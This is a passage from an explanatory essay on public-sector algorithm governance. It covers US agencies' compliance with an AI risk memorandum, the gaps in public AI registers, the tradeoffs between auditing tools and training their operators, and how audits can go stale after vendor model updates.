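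An agency's chief AI officer may waive a requirement for a particular tool if meeting it would increase the overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical work. The officer must give written reasons, report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, publish a summary and confirm each year that the waiver is still valid. Small, temporary pilots are exempt if the officer certifies them. An agency must stop using any high-impact tool that does not comply and has no waiver or exemption. The memorandum creates no rights for the public, so a person harmed by a non-compliant tool can't sue over the non-compliance alone.

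### What happened at the US deadline

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply. FedScoop, a government technology news site, contacted 28 of them for its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Veterans Affairs had completed the compliance fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, including tools that help to review colonoscopies, and had moved four others back to development or retired them. The rule therefore seems to have prompted at least some agencies to reconsider their AI uses.

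Other agencies did less. NASA said its only high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its inventory showed the independent review was unfinished. The Department of Energy reclassified two uses as not high-impact, which exempted them from the requirements. The departments of Justice, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services were among those that had posted no update. Waivers were rare, perhaps because reclassifying a tool or missing the deadline was easier.

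Homeland Security is the most worrying case because its tools affect people's liberty. In January 2026, FedScoop reported that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) was using a face-matching app, Mobile Fortify, before finishing the impact assessment or the plans for monitoring harm. The department posted its updated AI inventory in July, more than three months late. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* found that the department had filled in most of the safeguard sections for high-impact uses, but that some other changes made the inventory worse.

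For example, ICE relabelled a licence-plate reader as a pilot, although it had been operational since September 2025, and deleted the information on its safeguards. Customs and Border Protection downgraded an identity tool for travellers without giving a reason and erased the tool's safeguard entries. ICE retired its "Hurricane Score", which since 2019 had rated people from one to five on how likely they were to abscond. Retiring it may have been right, but the inventory did not show how accurate the score had been over those seven years.

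Such downgrades show that the phrase "principal basis" is weak, because an agency can argue that an officer makes the decision and the tool only helps. Homeland Security argued along these lines when it downgraded a visa database with face recognition, which it described as an advanced search function. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in* (2026) reports that the government's personnel office reasoned similarly about federal hiring, saying that AI that supports the evaluation of applicants probably falls outside the stricter category. But a tool can strongly influence people who are formally free to ignore it. Under the memorandum, AI can be high-impact even with human oversight, so agencies should have to support these claims with records of how often staff depart from the tool's output.

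The memorandum was still guiding agencies' policies in October 2026, when Homeland Security released a new directive that partly follows it and had been in effect since September. According to FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (2026), the directive lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of its requirements, including its bans on certain uses. A waiver must be consistent with law and government-wide policy, so the memorandum's reporting rules should still apply when the officer waives a safeguard the memorandum requires, but they do not clearly apply to waivers of the department's own bans. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, pointed out that the officer could lift those bans without notifying the public or setting an expiry date.

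Staff shortages may weaken oversight as much as waivers do. In *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026), an Agriculture Department technology official says cuts have made human oversight unsustainable. A requirement to train operators achieves little if the agency has too few of them to review the tool's output.

### What public registers reveal

The UK requires central government departments to publish records of algorithms that significantly influence decisions about the public or deal with the public directly. This public register can't replace inspections, but people can use it to find out about algorithms that could be inspected. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found only 33 records in January 2025. The government has added more since, but nobody can tell how complete the register is without also counting the tools in use. The requirement does not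 extend to local police forces, hospital trusts or schools, so it misses most of the services where people encounter these tools.

The Dutch audit office counted the government's AI systems in 2024 and found only 5% of them in the national register. Some of the unregistered systems were experiments or low-risk office tools, so their absence matters less than the percentage suggests. Still, a citizen who found no entry for an agency could not conclude that it used no AI.

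Federal inventories of AI tools in the United States have also been incomplete. According to Lawfare, records that campaigners obtained through a lawsuit showed that ICE had about 42 AI tools in May 2024, while the public inventory listed 23. Inventories may also include very little information about the tools they list. New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory* found that Homeland Security's 2024 inventory included questions about adverse impacts, differences between demographic groups and appeals, but that these were left unanswered in 90% of cases.

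Even a complete entry is the agency's own description. The UK template includes questions about a model's performance and the training its users need, but no independent body has to confirm the answers before publication. A defence lawyer who consulted OXREC's entry in the Dutch register in December 2025 would have learned that the tool existed, but not that its software had been using the wrong formula for seven years.

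## Can either safeguard replace the other?

The law mostly leaves agencies to decide how to divide their money between auditing a tool and training the people who use it. Some people would start with training and others with audit. Others think each works properly only alongside the other.

### The case for starting with training

An operator can prevent harm on the day a tool makes a mistake, whereas an auditor may not arrive for years. Operators also have information that the tool doesn't. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examines an alert about treating high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Users overrode it 742 of the 1,243 times it appeared, and a common theme in their written comments was that the patient could not tolerate the recommended drug.

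Training is also cheaper to begin, because an agency can brief its staff without hiring outside experts or negotiating access with a vendor. And operators sometimes discover systematic faults themselves. Healthcare IT News' *How 'cranky comments' can help spot CDS alert errors* describes 68 alert malfunctions that researchers collected from American healthcare institutions. The malfunctions were most often discovered through user reports, for example to the help desk.

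*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* provides the best field evidence for this position. It studied child-welfare call workers in Allegheny County, who used a tool that scored cases from 1 to 20. Workers sent about 30% of cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15 for investigation, but almost 60% of the cases in that range whose correct score was higher. Their suspicions were usually well founded. After an investigation, the county accepted more than half of these underscored cases for services, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

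The workers did less well when the tool overstated the risk. The tool marked its highest-risk cases for mandatory investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to skip one. Workers investigated 66% of all the cases marked this way, and 57% of those marked by mistake. They don't appear to have realised that the software was faulty, so it went on producing wrong scores. They had also learned the job before the tool arrived, and the researchers did not know whether staff hired later would do as well.

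### The case for starting with audit

Users can't report faults they don't notice. The collection of 68 malfunctions included only faults that somebody had found. OXREC's swapped formulas produced ordinary-looking scores, so they would not have appeared in such a collection until inspectors read the code. Differences between groups are just as hard to see. The counselor in the earlier example would have needed almost 14 years to detect one, and the Court of Appeal in *Bridges* did not accept officers' checks of individual matches as a test for bias.

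Repairing a tool also leaves operators with fewer errors to catch. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 errors a year, 600 of them because of a single fault. If an auditor finds the fault and the agency repairs it, those 600 errors stop. If the agency instead trains operators who catch 30% of all errors, they will prevent 300 a year, minus any errors they add by overriding correct outputs. The agency will also have to train every new operator to maintain that rate.

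But the repair leaves 400 errors a year, many of them in unusual cases that no auditor will see. An audit also prevents nothing until someone acts on it. Britain's police chiefs, for example, kept using a face search they knew was biased.

### How each can improve the other

The third position is that an agency gets more from both safeguards when it connects them. Auditors can measure where a tool is weak, and trainers can use those failure cases to teach operators. Auditors can also use records of when operators overrode the tool to decide where to look.

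Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, tried this at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group. They counted overrides for about 1,500 alerts that interrupt staff, and found that 11 alerts accounted for nearly half of the total. One of these warned staff when a patient's isolation precautions did not match the infection, and its overrides rose sharply in April 2023. Technical specialists found no error in its logic and no recent software change, so an auditor who read only the code would have passed it. Interviews with staff pointed to a change in hospital policy, as Mayo had stopped requiring everyone to wear masks at about that time.

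A high number of overrides does not always mean that an alert is broken. Some of Mayo's most overridden alerts existed to satisfy regulators, and staff may simply have found them a nuisance. *Cranky comments* (Aaron, McEvoy and Ray, 2019) found that the number of comments staff left on an alert did not predict whether it was faulty, but that strongly negative comments were a warning sign. It suggests that even organisations with few resources could find broken alerts by searching the comments for a list of angry words.

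This depends on operators recording meaningful reasons. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, a study of two Saudi hospitals, found that staff had selected no reason for 37.7% of the alerts they overrode. They typed an explanation for fewer than 0.5%, and 68% of those entries were meaningless characters, such as a single letter. Overrides also can't lead an auditor to a fault that operators miss, so the auditor should examine a random sample of cases in which nobody objected.

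### Green's argument against relying on operators

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, thinks that governments expect far too much of operators. For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by a computer, 14 emphasise that staff must keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. The sample is not representative, since ten of the documents concern American risk scores in criminal justice and child welfare. The survey also predates the final version of the EU's AI Act.

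Green argues that people often can't do the oversight these policies ask of them. Police in London, for example, judged a live face-recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Part of the problem is that agencies adopt a tool because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to recognise its mistakes, which is harder than making the prediction themselves.

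Requiring human oversight can do harm if the overseers can't catch a tool's errors, because officials and the public believe they will and accept a flawed tool they might otherwise reject. Green finds this reasoning in *Loomis*, where the Wisconsin court allowed judges to see COMPAS scores as long as the scores did not determine the sentence. There is no reason to show a judge the score unless it can change a sentence, and if it can, the court should have asked whether it was good enough.

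Under Green's alternative, an agency would have to justify a tool in writing before using it. It would ask whether the use is acceptable at all, how much the decision depends on individual judgment, and how well the tool performs in rigorous, open tests. If the decision needs a lot of judgment and the tool is unreliable, people should decide without it. If the agency wanted operators to oversee the tool, it would have to show that they can, first in experiments with members of the public and then with the kind of staff it employs. It would then publish its case and wait for approval from the public or an elected body. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, city departments already need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

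Green would test the operator and the tool together and keep monitoring them after launch, for instance to see whether overrides differ by race. This differs from putting audit first, because an auditor could correctly find that a tool is accurate even though operators make worse decisions with it.

One reply is that someone must still handle exceptions and appeals. The Spanish widow whom BOSCO wrongly refused a discount needed an official who could read her papers and reverse the decision, even if the software was accurate for everyone else. Green does not propose removing people from decisions, but warns that a right to human review puts the burden on those already harmed, many of whom lack the knowledge or means to exercise that right. Agencies therefore need both competent staff to hear appeals and a tool that makes appeals rare.

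Green's plan could also keep out useful tools. If an agency can't afford the experiments, its staff continue to decide without help, even though their judgment may not have been tested either. That is a serious problem where unaided decisions are poor. A fair test should compare operators who have the tool with operators who don't, so that the agency learns how good its present decisions are.

Some operators do oversee tools well. The call workers corrected many wrong scores, about a tenth of the judges in the bail study beat the algorithm, and people in the traffic-light experiment improved after learning the AI's weak areas. These successes are a reason to test each arrangement instead of assuming that oversight always fails, but they don't justify policies that assume it works.

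### Who takes the blame

Nominal oversight can also be unfair to the overseer. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such a person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A human operator who had little control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Operators made the accident worse by shutting off pumps that were supplying cooling water. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, and the reading the operators relied on instead was misleading. Managers had also ignored repeated problems with the filters where the accident began. News reports in the following weeks mainly blamed human error.

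Green describes a case in which Detroit police wrongly arrested a man because of a mistaken face match. The system's vendors and the police chief blamed the officers' investigation, which the chief called "sloppy", and the department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and it was the chief and the vendors, not the detective, who had decided that police should use it.

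How much blame an operator deserves depends on what they could have known and done. The Detroit match was clearly wrong, according to Green, so the officers could have noticed the error. A Dutch probation officer could not have seen that OXREC's formulas were swapped. Green would not make operators immune from blame, but argues that leaders should not blame staff for failing at a task that nobody had shown they could do.

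Audits can protect operators by establishing the cause of a failure before they are blamed for it. Elish notes that technicians largely escaped blame for accidents involving the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine with a lethal software bug. By the time the accidents became public, months of inquiries had already established that the manufacturer was at fault.

But an audit that covers only the tool can have the opposite effect. Under the certification rules Elish describes, an aircraft's autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, only the pilot seems to have failed. Training can shift blame to the operator in the same way if an agency treats a course certificate as proof that the operator should have known better. Elish discusses a few famous accidents, which can't show how often this happens, but an agency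 can guard against it by recording which weaknesses it told operators about.

### How long a fault lasts between audits

Operators matter most in the time before an audit finds a fault. Suppose a fault arises at a random time, an agency audits the tool every *T* years, and each audit has a probability *d* of finding the fault. On average, the next audit is *T* ÷ 2 years away. Each time an audit misses the fault, people have to wait another *T* years, and the average number of misses is 1/*d* − 1. The fault therefore lasts on average

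*T*/2 + *T*(1/*d* − 1) = *T*(1/*d* − 1/2) years

If an audit takes place every three years and has a 60% chance of finding a fault each time, the fault will go undetected for an average of 3.5 years. Running the same audit every year reduces this to about 1.2 years. A crude annual check with a 25% chance of finding the fault would match the thorough audit every three years, so an agency may benefit more from frequent, simple checks than from occasional thorough ones.

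The formula assumes that each audit has the same chance of finding what earlier ones missed. That is too optimistic if every audit leaves out the same evidence. An auditor who never obtains outcome data could miss a population mismatch forever. The formula also leaves out the time an agency takes to make the repair.

It also doesn't cover faults present from the start, like those in OXREC. If the first audit comes three years after launch, such a fault lasts five years on average. If the agency also audits the tool just before launch, the average falls to two years, because 60% of such faults never reach the public.

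In the meantime, some operators can limit the damage. Suppose a fault that arises after launch gives 500 people a year a wrong result. It will affect 1,750 people on average with audits every three years, compared with about 580 with annual audits. Operators would have to correct two-thirds of the wrong results to make up the difference. The Allegheny workers, who had the correct records to consult, rejected 43% of the cases that their tool had wrongly marked for mandatory investigation. Probation officers using OXREC could have corrected few of its errors, except by luck.

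Operators can do more by reporting problems. If their complaints led the agency to find and repair the fault within six months, only 250 people would receive a wrong result. Someone at the agency would have to read the complaints and be able to order a check without waiting for the next audit.

### When an update changes the tool

An update can make both an audit and a list of failure cases outdated at the same time. Wright, Ai and colleagues (2018) found in *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* that hospital alerts often went wrong after system upgrades or changes to the codes the alerts relied on.

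The problem is worse with assistants based on large language models, because an outside company often runs the model and decides when to change it. A benefits office might use such an assistant to summarise applications. An auditor finds its summaries equally accurate for all groups, and trainers teach staff that it tends to leave out irregular income. If the company then replaces the model, the audit describes a model the office no longer uses. Staff still check for irregular income, but the new model might be leaving out dependent children instead.

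*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) measured how quickly this can happen. In September 2025, four commercial models decided whether to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in name, gender and university. A year later, the companies had retired two of the models, and a third was no longer available through the service used for the test. The fourth, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, was still available under the same name, but it favoured founders from elite universities about four-fifths as much as before. Facchini could not establish what had caused the change.

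Companies don't always give customers time to prepare. Facchini found that they promised between zero and six months' notice of changes, and failed to give the promised notice in both cases that could be checked. Google began redirecting requests for one model to its successor eight weeks after releasing it.

Every model in every round favoured founders from elite universities, so the first audit correctly predicted the direction of the bias in later models, though not its size. Investment decisions are very different from benefit claims, where the bias could change more or less from one model to the next. Still, an agency could reasonably use an old audit to decide what to test in a new model, as long as it doesn't treat the old error rates as current.

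Facchini recommends repeating an audit whenever the model changes, and recording which version produced each response. The benefits office could keep a few hundred past applications with correct summaries and run them through each new version. Trainers could then use the mistakes to update the failure list. This test wouldn't cover new kinds of application, so staff should know when the model has changed and check more summaries in full for the first few weeks. An agency that runs a model on its own computers can choose when to update it, but needs the staff and equipment to run it.

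### What should a small agency pay for first?

An agency that can't afford both safeguards should first ask whether its operators have real power to override the tool. Formal authority is not enough if they have 15 seconds per case. If operators lack real power, as with BOSCO, the agency should spend its money on an audit and on handling appeals, or give staff that power before training them.

The number of cases matters because an audit costs roughly the same however many people a tool scores, whereas the cost of training rises with the number of staff. Suppose an audit costs $40,000 and has a 60% chance of finding a fault that affects 2% of cases. If the tool handles 50,000 cases a year, the audit will prevent an average of 600 errors over the next year, at about $67 each. If it handles 500 cases, the audit will prevent an average of six, at about $6,700 each. An agency with so few cases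 would do better to share an audit with others and train its few operators on weaknesses that auditors elsewhere have already found.

Agencies should often give more weight to whether a harm is reversible than to cost. If an agency underpays a grant, it can pay the difference later, so it could start with trained staff and correct mistakes as they come to light. But if a tool's mistake sends someone to jail, the agency can't give back that time, and an audit three years later comes too late. An agency that can't afford to test such a tool before launch should not use it yet.

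The speed of feedback affects how operators learn. Nurses often find out within days whether a patient had sepsis, so practice and experience can reinforce each other. When feedback takes years, as with a dropout score, the agency should pay for an analysis of past records before it trains anyone.

Applied to some of the tools in the four services and to BOSCO, these considerations lead to different first purchases.

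| Tool | Can operators override it? | Can the agency undo the harm? | How soon do operators learn the outcome? | First purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidy software like BOSCO | No | Mostly, by paying arrears | Only if applicants complain | Audit of the code, and staff for appeals |
| Sepsis alert | Yes | Often not | Days | Silent test on local patients, then training on the failures it reveals |
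| Reoffending score | Yes, but many follow it | Often not | Years, if ever | Audit before use |
| Dropout score in a small district | Yes | Partly | Four years | Share of a joint audit, then training if the district has support to offer |

An agency that cannot afford any of these purchases can still test its software after every update on a dozen cases with known answers, and ask someone to read what operators write when they override the software.
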